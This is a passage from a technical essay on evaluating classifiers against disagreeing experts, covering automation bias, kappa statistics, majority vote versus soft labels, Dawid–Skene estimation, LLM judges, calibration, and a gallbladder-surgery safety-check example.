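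Those figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap also includes the benefit of correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the figures to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated.

A newer experiment has neither problem. In July 2026, AuntMinnie reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that ten readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues put the readers' median experience at 14 years. The tool's false alarms did not mislead them, as specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked. An assessor should therefore not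 assume that anchoring affects misses and false alarms equally.

A model's output can still bias expert judgements when they are collected on a rating scale. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), readers rated their suspicion of an aneurysm on a scale. When the AI falsely marked a finding, the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated "unremarkable" fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, while the number for very experienced readers stayed at 19 of 30.

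The obvious remedy is to record the expert's answer before showing the classifier's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start accepted 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who had to commit to a provisional answer first. After seeing the AI's answers, the second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step did not clearly slow the radiologists down.

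People who answer first can still be swayed by what they see next. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), readers gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and students' accuracy by 9.6. The assessor should therefore compute the risk from the first answers and record any revisions separately. The revisions are still useful because experts overlook things. In the annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators also saw model output only after their first judgement, and the model identified some examples that people had missed.

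An assessor who must use ratings of displayed predictions can measure how much the display anchors those ratings. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tests language models that score whether a displayed decision is correct. The test flips the displayed decision, keeps all the evidence the same, and records how far and in which direction the score moves.

The same method should work on people, if different people see the two versions. On a 1-to-5 scale with two classes, someone who would rate "positive" a 4 should rate "negative" about a 2, so the average ratings for the two versions should add up to roughly 6. If the averages are 4.2 and 2.6, the extra 0.8 is a sign that people tend to agree with whichever label they are shown.

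### How many experts, and whether they talk

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) looked at 167 datasets for testing AI on eye images. Of these, 17% had been labelled by one grader, 26% by two, and 25% by three or more. The number was unspecified for the rest. Detecting disagreement takes at least two graders. Two can't resolve it by majority vote, but three always can if there are only two classes.

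Voting fixes some mistakes but not those that most voters make. The three retina specialists in Krause and colleagues' study each missed between 18% and 26% of the cases that were moderate or worse. Their majority vote missed 25 of 210 (11.9%), which the specialists found only through discussion. Overall, discussion raised the severity grade of 97 images and lowered it for 16.

This is partly because signs of this disease can be tiny. When the team compared the ophthalmologists' votes with the consensus, the most common cause of disagreement (36%) was a missed microaneurysm, a small bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% came from mistaking specks of dust and other artefacts for disease, or disease for artefacts. If only one of three specialists spots a microaneurysm, the other two will outvote them, but in a discussion that specialist can point it out.

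The choice of standard also changed how good the software looked. The table gives AUROC for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Reference standard | Older model | Older model with sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Sharper images account for about three quarters of the improvement from the older model to the final one when judged by the vote, but only about two fifths when judged by the consensus. For detecting mild or worse disease, resolution mattered more by the consensus. Raising it took AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984 by that standard, but gained less than one point by the vote. A developer using only the vote might have concluded that resolution hardly mattered for mild disease. The final model had an advantage on the consensus standard because the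 team had chosen its settings using other images with consensus labels.

Newer evidence on how much the standard matters is mixed. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (2024) pooled studies of software that finds broken bones. Sensitivity was 0.92 and specificity 0.89 in the eight studies that used a group of experts as the standard, and both were 0.90 in the seven that used something else. Perhaps experts agree more easily on fractures than on microaneurysms. But the two sets of studies also differed in other ways, which could hide an effect of the standard.

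A cleaner design is to have the same person re-grade part of every dataset. The study protocol *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025) plans this for prostate biopsies from many hospitals. If the AI's performance still differs between hospitals on the biopsies that one pathologist re-graded, different grading habits do not explain the difference.

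Discussion has its own problems. The most senior person may simply win, and agreement reached that way is no better than one opinion. It is also expensive. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) describes a sensible compromise, in which nobody sees the AI's output:

1. Three specialists label each image independently.
2. If they disagree, each looks again after seeing the others' labels.
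3. If they still disagree, a senior ophthalmologist decides.

The assessor should keep the labels from the first step, because they are the only record of how much the experts disagreed. How to treat votes that stay split is decided in the scoring. A pilot round also helps expose differences in the experts' definitions. Krause and colleagues discovered only through discussion that some of their specialists were defining a related eye condition differently.

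Evaluators should avoid the common shortcut of having experts review only the cases where a classifier disagrees with the original label. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (2026), pathologists made their diagnoses without AI, and experts later reviewed only the cases where the AI disagreed. Where the two agreed, the original diagnosis stood. Suppose the AI disagrees on 50 of 1,000 biopsies and the reviewers side with it on 20. Its error count falls from 50 to 30. If the AI and the pathologist made the same mistake on another 15, those count as correct because nobody reviews them. For a two-class decision, this kind of review can raise the AI's measured accuracy but never lower it. Reviewing a random sample of the agreed cases as well would reveal shared mistakes.

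### Measuring agreement

Suppose two experts each label 100 lesions:

| | Expert B: benign | Expert B: malignant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: benign | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Expert A: malignant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90%, which sounds good. But both say "benign" nine times in ten, so they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

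κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the experts assigned their labels at random in these proportions, both would say "benign" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of lesions and "malignant" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, the kappa of 0.44 is less misleading than the raw agreement of 90%, because the experts agreed on only 5 of the 15 lesions that at least one of them called malignant.

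Kappa depends on how common each class is. If the same two experts agreed on 45 benign and 45 malignant lesions and disagreed on the other 10, with each calling five of those malignant, agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Label-changing edits often make the classes more balanced, so kappa may be higher on a set of edits than on the originals even if the experts find the edits no easier to label. Reporting the whole table of the two experts' labels is therefore safer than reporting kappa alone.

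Fleiss' kappa handles more than two judges, and quadratic-weighted kappa penalises disagreements on a graded scale by the square of their size. Krause and colleagues' specialist vote had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the later consensus, yet it missed one in eight of the moderate or worse cases. Kappa was still high because most images showed no disease and one-step errors lower it only slightly.

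Anchoring can also produce a high kappa. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 among the radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start and 0.49 among those who first answered without them. Both the difference and the groups were small, but the result shows why agreement among experts who have all seen the same prediction is poor evidence that they are right.

### Asking for rules instead of labels

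Experts can also state a rule once and let a program apply it. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, surveyed five clinicians about prostate cancer. For each feature of a patient, the clinicians said how an increase would affect the chance of survival if nothing else changed. The team took the features on which most of them agreed, discussed these with a clinical colleague, and settled on nine for which an increase should only lower the chance of survival, such as age, tumour stage and PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer).

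They then trained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, on the records of 68,345 patients to predict survival ten years after treatment. To check a rule, they set one feature to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predicted survival, and repeated this for each possible value. The resulting curve should never rise. It rose in places for tumour stage, PSA and a measure of how abnormal the cancer cells looked, and not only where there were few patients. A second model, with the nine rules built into its training, had the same AUROC of 0.77, so the difference between the models was visible from the five-person survey but not from the test score.

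If the rule is right, an assessor can use it to test any number of counterfactual patients without further labels. It's better to check patients one by one, because an average curve can fall steadily while the predictions for many individual patients rise. The condition "if nothing else changed" can also produce impossible patients. One of the nine features is the overall stage of the cancer, which doctors work out partly from the tumour stage, so raising one while holding the other fixed may describe a patient who couldn't exist.

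Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could recognise the rule-following model from its predictions. Six clinicians compared the two kinds of model on 216 patients, 36 each. For each patient, they saw one chart per model, showing the five features that most influenced its prediction, and chose the better one. They chose the rule-following model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance.

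The team stresses a more hopeful result: the more the two models' explanations differed for a patient, the more likely the clinician was to choose the rule-following one (p = 0.031). But if clinicians recognised it when the difference was large and guessed otherwise, they should have chosen it more than half the time overall, and the interval leaves little room for that. The format may be the cause, because a chart for one patient shows that age lowered the prediction but not whether the prediction would keep falling as the patient got older. The models were also trained on only 400 patients each, and only one clinician saw each patient, so the experiment can't show how far the clinicians would have agreed with each other.

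The doctors' knowledge was thus easy to collect as rules but hard to collect as preferences between models. An assessor who wants to know whether a classifier respects a known relationship should ask experts about that relationship directly rather than ask them to choose between models.

### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human judges. In the *iFlip* experiments, for example, Wang and colleagues had three language models rate edited texts on the same qualities that their human participants rated.

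The result depends heavily on which model judges. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues checked 15 judge models against their human labels. People found that 80% of one set of edited news articles had changed class, while the judges' figures ranged from 31% to 62%. For movie reviews edited by the same model in the same way, people found 62% and the judges 84% to 88%. The judges therefore undercounted changes in the news articles and overcounted them in the reviews, so no single correction would fix both. (The paper's text describes the differences in its table as judges minus people, but these figures treat them as people minus judges, because the reverse would not keep every rate below 100%.) The people agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55.

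The judges whose judgements came closest to people's were most often models that were unrelated to the one that wrote the edits and had no extra training on the task. Models fine-tuned on the dataset were generally the most accurate on ordinary examples but often among the worst judges. Wang and colleagues suspect that overlap with the training data biased them. A fine-tuned judge may also have learned the same shortcuts as the classifier under test, in which case it will mark as correct the errors the assessor is looking for. All these judges were open models well behind today's best.

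*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar problem. A small language model wrote pairs of replies, one meant to satisfy a given criterion and one meant to violate it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The judge changed its verdict correctly on 186 of the 493 pairs (38%), changed it in the wrong direction on 88, and gave both replies the same verdict on 219 (44%, although the paper's text gives 39.6%). A judge like this would treat many label-changing edits as if they left the label unchanged.

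Judges also lean in different directions. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), models judged whether a text favoured side A, side B or neither. On the same clean texts, Llama leaned towards B and Gemma towards A. If an assessor labelled the original inputs with one judge and the edited ones with another, some of the flipped labels would result from differences between the judges, not from the edits. The paper avoids this by comparing each judge's answer with its own earlier one, which measures only stability.

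A large panel of models helps less than one would expect, because the models make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models answer language-inference questions that many people had already answered. They measured how much the models' split of votes differed from the human split, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close.

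Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a question. One person's answer has an expected squared error of 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, and the average of m people's answers has an expected squared error of 0.48/m. A panel with a squared error of 0.16 is therefore equivalent to three people. On the three sets of questions, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

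Choosing judges for variety helps a little. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes brought the split of votes closer to that among people and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. None of these experiments involved specialist knowledge such as reading scans. An assessor who uses language models as judges should have people label a random sample of each kind of edit, without seeing the models' answers, and report how far the models' answers were from the people's labels for each kind.

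## Scoring a classifier against experts who disagree

Comparing a classifier's answers with the experts' labels is easy when the experts are unanimous, but when they disagree on a case, the assessor needs a rule for turning their labels into a reference standard. Which rule makes sense depends on why the experts disagree.

### Why experts disagree

| Cause | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
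| Slips | a specialist overlooks a tiny bulge in a blood vessel | a second look, or more experts |
| Differing skill | a trainee mistakes a speck of dust for disease | training, or more weight for better experts |
| Differing standards | two doctors draw the line between "mild" and "moderate" in different places | an agreed definition |
| Missing information | a photograph cannot show whether a mole has grown | the patient's history |
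| No single answer | a review praises the acting and condemns the plot | a different question |

In *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) distinguish annotation uncertainty, which comes from the labelling process, from inherent uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what an image shows. More experts or better training can reduce annotation uncertainty but usually not inherent uncertainty. Their framework doesn't cover disagreement about what the classes mean.

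In an informal exercise, two dermatologists discussed some of the most disputed photographs in a dataset of skin conditions and saw the original experts' labels. They blamed most of the disagreement on missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases on mistakes or inexperience. It's hard to replace this kind of discussion with statistics, because a 3–2 split looks the same whether two experts made mistakes or the photograph is ambiguous.

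### Majority vote

The usual rule is to take the majority's label as correct. This works well if each case has one right answer and the experts make independent mistakes. If three such experts are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time.

A majority vote discards the margin, so a 3–2 split counts the same as a unanimous panel. In an example from Stutz and colleagues, six dermatologists each listed possible diagnoses for one photograph in order of likelihood. The dataset's rule gives a first choice one point, a second choice half a point and a third choice a third of a point, and tied diagnoses share the points for their rank. Hemangioma, a growth of blood vessels, got 2.83 points and melanoma got 2.33.

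The official label was therefore hemangioma, and a classifier that answered "melanoma" would be marked wrong, although five of the six dermatologists had listed melanoma and only four had listed hemangioma. One of them put hemangioma first and melanoma second. If that dermatologist had swapped the two, melanoma would have won by the same margin.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of experts who chose each class. If three of five experts call a review positive, its soft label is 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative, and a classifier that answers "positive" gets 0.6 of a point.

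Suppose panels of five label 1,000 edited reviews. They are unanimous on 700, split 4–1 on 200 and split 3–2 on 100. A classifier that always gives the majority's answer has a disagreement rate of zero when scored against the majority vote. Scored against soft labels, its rate is (200 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.4)/1,000 = 8%. No classifier can get a lower rate against soft labels on these reviews, so an assessor who uses them should report this minimum next to the classifier's own rate.

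Soft labels give a slip the same weight as a considered judgement. They are also imprecise for small panels, since three experts can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The share of experts who choose a diagnosis is also not the probability that it is correct. If six of ten dermatologists call a lesion malignant, the chance of cancer may be far from 60%, because all ten may be looking at the same misleading photograph.

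Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, extended AUROC to soft labels. An image that six of ten experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. If pᵢ is the positive share for image i, then

soft AUROC = Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n⁺n⁻)

where the sum covers all pairs in which the classifier scores image j above image i, n⁺ is the sum of all the pᵢ, and n⁻ is the sum of all the (1 − pᵢ). With unanimous panels, this is the ordinary AUROC. With split panels, even an ideal classifier scores below 1. For example, if nine in ten experts call half the images positive and one in ten calls the other half positive, a classifier that separates the two halves perfectly scores about 0.90.

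Lionetti and colleagues compared four standard image networks on nine tasks with skin photographs and chest X-rays. On several tasks, scoring with soft labels changed which network ranked first. The soft-label rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations. The sample of networks was small, and students rather than doctors rated the skin photographs, but rankings also changed among entries from a public chest X-ray leaderboard. The study does not establish that the models ranked first under soft labels would serve patients better.

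### Estimating each expert's errors

Majority votes and soft labels give every expert the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an alternative that estimates how often each expert makes each kind of mistake. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes it as one of the most influential models for combining labels from many people.

The model assumes that every case has one true class, which nobody observes. It has two sets of unknowns:

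- π(k) is the share of cases whose true class is k.
- θₘ(j | k) is the probability that expert m answers j when the true class is k. For one expert, these numbers form a table called a confusion matrix.

If experts' errors are independent given the true class, the probability of their answers to a case of class k is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers, θ₁(z₁ | k) × θ₂(z₂ | k) × …, where zₘ is expert m's answer.

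The estimation alternates between guessing the true classes and guessing the error rates, a procedure called expectation–maximisation. Let qᵢ(k) be the current probability that case i belongs to class k. With the formulas given in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the steps are:

1. Start with the vote shares as the first values of qᵢ(k).
2. Set π(k) to the average of qᵢ(k) over all cases. For each expert, set θₘ(j | k) to the sum of qᵢ(k) over the cases the expert labelled j, divided by the sum of qᵢ(k) over all the cases the expert labelled.
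3. Recompute qᵢ(k) as π(k) times the product of the experts' θₘ(zᵢₘ | k), and rescale so that the probabilities for each case add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the procedure estimates that expert A correctly classifies 90% of lesions in each class and experts B and C 60%. A calls a lesion malignant, while B and C call it benign. These answers have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the lesion is malignant and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is benign. If the classes are equally common, the probability of malignancy is 0.144/0.180 = 80%, so the lesion is labeled malignant despite the majority vote. If only 10% of lesions are malignant, the probability is 31% and the label is benign.

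This procedure suits panels whose members differ in skill. But it uses no true answers, so its only evidence that A is good is A's agreement with the estimated classes. If B and C trained together and share a mistaken habit, their agreement may raise their estimated skill and lower A's. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists among the model's assumptions that experts' errors are independent and that each expert's behaviour is constant.

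*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model also ignores how hard each case is. It assumes an expert is equally accurate on easy and hard cases, which is false for tiny signs of disease that most experts miss on the same image. An extension called GLAD gives each case its own difficulty. The probability that expert m labels case i correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−αₘβᵢ)), where αₘ is the expert's ability and βᵢ is how easy the case is. As βᵢ approaches zero, this probability approaches 1/2 for even the best expert.

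A panel can also be too small to determine the model's unknowns. With two experts and two classes, the model has five unknowns, but the votes provide only three independent frequencies. Three experts provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns. With five classes, each expert's confusion matrix alone has 20 free numbers, and *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes variants of the model to counter its tendency to overfit.

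The assumption of one true class is the hardest to defend when the question is subjective. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated a person looks, used the Dawid–Skene method to set its reference labels. If some annotators have a different idea of what boredom looks like, the method counts their differing labels as errors.

### Averaging over plausible labels

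Stutz and colleagues keep the uncertainty about the label and carry it into the score. They treat the panel as a sample from a wider pool of experts and ask what the whole pool might think:

1. For each case, use the panel's votes to build a probability distribution over the shares of opinion in the pool.
2. Draw many sets of shares from this distribution.
3. For each draw, take the class with the largest share as correct and score the classifier.
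4. Average the scores.

In the simplest version, the draws come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares. Its parameters are the panel's shares multiplied by a reliability γ, which is roughly the effective number of experts.

With γ = 5, the majority's label ranks first in 69% of draws for a 3–2 split and 94% for a 4–1 split. Stutz and colleagues call this figure annotation certainty. A classifier that gives the majority's answer on the 3–2 case scores 0.69 by this measure, 1 by majority vote and 0.6 by soft label. The 0.6 estimates the chance that one more expert would agree with the majority, while the 0.69 estimates the chance that a very large panel would have the same majority.

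On the skin dataset, the label was uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases, and the measured accuracy of classifiers varied by up to 4%. Their ordinary scores were usually better than their averaged scores. A second statistical model, which treats each dermatologist's list as a series of choices, gave different figures from the first.

Someone also has to choose γ. If γ were 50, the same 60–40 split would have a certainty of about 92%. When there is no good basis for choosing a value, Stutz and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of values. In the Dirichlet version, a unanimous panel has a certainty of 100% even if it has only two members, so the method does not account for the risk that a small panel agrees by chance.

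### How disputed cases can hide a weak model

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that disagreement among experts lowers everyone's score, including a good expert's. If a share p of experts choose the majority label, another expert from the same pool should choose it with probability p, so that expert's expected accuracy is also p. On 100 cases with p = 0.6, the chance of matching the majority label in at least 80 is about 1 in 60,000. With p = 0.9, it is above 99%.

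A panel of five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert for the presence of various findings, and three other radiologists labelled the same images. Measured against the panel's labels, the other three had an average accuracy of 0.95 where all five panel members agreed and 0.63 where only three did.

Random mistakes do not explain these figures. If each radiologist had misread a random 5% of images, a new radiologist would still have matched a 3–2 majority about 90% of the time, but the measured rate was 63%. The disagreement was therefore concentrated on particular images, though we cannot tell from these figures whether those images lacked information or the radiologists applied different standards.

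A random guesser gets 50% on any yes-or-no question. An expert can beat the guesser by almost 50 points on unanimous cases, but by only about 10 points where p = 0.6. The more disputed cases a test set contains, the closer a weak model's score will be to an expert's. The table gives accuracy for detecting support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. Newer models have since replaced both of those in the table.

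| Panel | Images | Radiologists | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 agree | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4 of 5 agree | 105 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 3 of 5 agree | 50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| All images | 500 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The models' weakness was visible in the overall score here because the experts were unanimous on most of the images. If the numbers of unanimous and 3–2 images had been swapped, with the same results at each level of agreement, Gemini 3's overall gap would have been about 9 points instead of 21.

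Elangovan and colleagues' most striking example is weaker evidence. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 had an F1 score of 0.66 overall, close to the radiologists' 0.68, but on the 162 unanimous images it scored 0.35 against their 0.70. Only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could account for the difference. F1 also falls when positive cases are rare, so comparing it between levels of agreement mixes the effect of agreement with the effect of rarity. The gap in accuracy was 7 points on the unanimous images and 6 overall.

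Disputed cases can also make models harder to compare. On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, four language models had accuracies from 0.69 to 0.89 on unanimous pairs and from 0.50 to 0.61 on pairs where three of five annotators agreed. The differences were smaller on the disputed pairs, but with about 1,600 of those pairs, the models still ranked in the same order. On a small test set, noise could easily have hidden the differences.

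Elangovan and colleagues therefore propose reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, along with the number of experts, the number of cases and the share of positive cases at each level. This requires no further labelling if the assessor has kept the individual labels. They consider this breakdown essential when even experts score low. For two-class questions, they regard overall scores below 80% as an unreliable basis for judging a model.

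Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, held out each of three dermatologists in turn and scored that dermatologist and three inexpensive AI models against the other two. On the strictest measure, whether the first diagnosis matched the other two dermatologists' combined first choice, the best model scored 29.1% and the held-out dermatologists scored 28.6%. On the loosest measure, whether any listed diagnosis appeared on either of the other two dermatologists' lists, the model scored 68.4% and the held-out dermatologists scored 74.4%.

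The comparison is fair in that it scores the model and the dermatologist against the same reference standard. But matching a dermatologist who agrees with colleagues 29% of the time is weak evidence of expertise. The test also covered only 78 cases, which were harder than average because of how the researchers had to select them.

### Why expert agreement is not a ceiling

A classifier can agree with experts more than they agree with each other, because its answers need not vary the way theirs do. People often assume this is impossible. Elangovan and colleagues come close to that assumption when they write that, at p = 0.6, the expected accuracy of any classifier is 60%, but their formula applies only to someone whose answers vary in the same way as the experts' answers.

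Take the three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time. Any two of them agree on 68% of cases. Their majority is right on 89.6%, so a perfect model matches it on 89.6%. A fourth expert matches it when both are right or both are wrong:

0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2 = 73.8%

The perfect model therefore does much better than another expert.

Even on questions with no right answer, a model can also match a panel's majority more often than another expert does, by always giving the more popular answer. If 60% of all experts would say "yes" to a question, a panel of five has a "yes" majority 68% of the time. A model that always says "yes" matches the panel that often, while another expert matches it only 54% of the time. With a panel of 101, these figures are about 98% and 60%.

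*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed in simulations that a model can agree with annotators better than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators labelled cases at random, with probabilities that depended on one measurement. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. The model could still score higher when the annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes". It scored lower when they relied heavily on a second measurement that the model did not have.

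Elangovan and colleagues reply that models can outscore people on disputed cases by chance. At p = 0.6, a score between 50 and 70 out of 100 has a probability of 97%, so a model at 67 and a person at 57 need not differ in ability. This is a fair warning about a single small test, but it explains neither the arithmetic above nor Richie and colleagues' result, which averages 100 simulated tests. Both papers can be right on their main points, since a good model can exceed the experts' agreement even if we cannot identify it from a small set of disputed cases.

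*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. The perfect model is consistent with this bound because it scores 89.6% and its true accuracy is 100%. But the bound can fail for a model that has learned to repeat the panel's mistakes.

### Confidence scores

Many classifiers report a probability with each answer. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, its answers are right 90% of the time when it reports 90%. When experts disagree about the cases, whether it is calibrated depends on what counts as right.

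In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that calibrating to majority labels can make a classifier overconfident. The standard calibration method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A higher T makes the classifier less confident, and developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled cases.

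The researchers built an artificial dataset with three groups of cases. In one group, the annotators split 70–30, always with the same majority. A classifier that gives the majority's answer for these cases is always right by the majority label, so temperature scaling pushes its confidence towards 100%, even though 30% of annotators disagree. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error (the average gap between reported confidence and accuracy) from 3.25% to 1.11% against majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split.

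The remedy is to choose the temperature T using soft labels, which record how annotators split on each case. For one network on a set of small photographs, this raised T from 2.03 to 3.18. Using one randomly chosen annotator's label per case worked as well as using the full split, because random choices average out over many cases. An assessor with little money can therefore check calibration with a single label for each input, as long as it comes from a randomly chosen annotator and not from a vote or discussion.

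The team's best method reduced calibration error against the annotators' split by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling. But for the two medical datasets, the team simulated the splits from assumptions about which conditions dermatologists confuse. A classifier calibrated this way also predicts how many experts would agree with it, not the chance that the patient has the disease.

Some classifiers return a set of classes that should contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* points out that if developers use majority labels to choose the size of these sets, the guarantee applies only to the majority label. Tao and colleagues cite shortfalls of up to 10% on dermatology data when the sets have to cover the range of labels the annotators actually gave.

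Asking a general-purpose model how confident it is does not avoid the problem. Dolphin and Knowles had their three models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The ratings were too high given how often dermatologists agreed, and at most weakly related to how difficult the case was.

### Whether to settle on one standard

The language researcher Barbara Plank is among those who argue that disagreement between annotators is useful information and that evaluators should keep it. A lone dissenter may have noticed something the others missed, or may speak for a group whose members read a text differently. Tao and colleagues cite Plank's work for the finding that models trained on majority labels inherit a bias against minority views. If evaluators discard these disagreements, nobody can later check whether a classifier fails mainly on the cases where one group of experts dissents.

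The case for a single standard starts with the decisions a classifier supports. A doctor either takes a biopsy or does not, and a bank has to apply the same rules to every applicant. If two radiologists disagree because they use different cut-offs for "enlarged", the hospital has not chosen a cut-off, and averaging their answers would not set one. Even reporting accuracy on high-risk cases requires deciding which cases are high-risk, and in the skin dataset most cases had some evidence for more than one level of risk.

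These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a decision needs one rule, but that rule does not have to be a majority vote. In the example with six dermatologists, melanoma received 27% of the points. A clinic might biopsy whenever melanoma receives at least 10%, since missing a melanoma is far worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Under that rule, "biopsy" is the right answer for this patient, and a classifier that confidently reported a hemangioma would be wrong even though it matched the official label. The clinic can apply such a rule only if the assessor has kept every expert's answer, and it should choose the threshold before anyone sees how the classifier scores.

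## Why errors gather on disputed cases

A classifier can stay within its error limit overall but exceed it on cases where experts disagree. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied this problem in software that checks a safety step in gallbladder surgery. They argue that improving the software can make the problem worse.

### The check before the first clip

To remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery that lead to it. The most feared mistake is cutting the main bile duct instead. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) put the rate of major bile duct injuries at about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. They cite an analysis of 252 injuries in which the main cause was nearly always that the surgeon misread the anatomy.

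Guidelines therefore ask surgeons to establish the "critical view of safety" before they clip anything. It has three criteria:

- The triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is separate from the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The software analyzes the video of the operation and either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to keep checking. A false confirmation is the dangerous error.

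Xiang and colleagues used 1,000 videos from a competition run by an American surgical society, SAGES. Each video shows the 90 seconds before the surgeon applies the first clip. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video independently. All 20 had passed an exam that required at least 75% agreement with expert ratings, so ignorance of the criteria is unlikely to explain most of their disagreements.

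A video counts as sufficient if at least two of its three raters marked each of the three criteria as met. Xiang and colleagues call an insufficient video "disputed" if one rater marked all three criteria as met, and "clear" if no rater did. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "disputed" because it leaves out videos that passed by two votes to one.

| | Sufficient | Disputed | Clear | Total |
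|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training videos | 205 | 135 | 360 | 700 |
| Test videos | 62 | 39 | 199 | 300 |

In the training set, 135 of the 495 insufficient videos (27%) were disputed.

### A limit that holds on average

Every second, the software estimates a probability for each of the three criteria and multiplies them. It confirms the view once the product has stayed above a threshold for three seconds. A video's score is the highest level the product sustained for three seconds.

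The standard way to limit false confirmations to 10% is to sort the 495 insufficient training videos by score and set the threshold at the 447th lowest. A new insufficient video is equally likely to land in any of the 496 positions below, between or above these scores. Of these, 49 are above the threshold, so the chance of a false confirmation is 49/496, or 9.9%.

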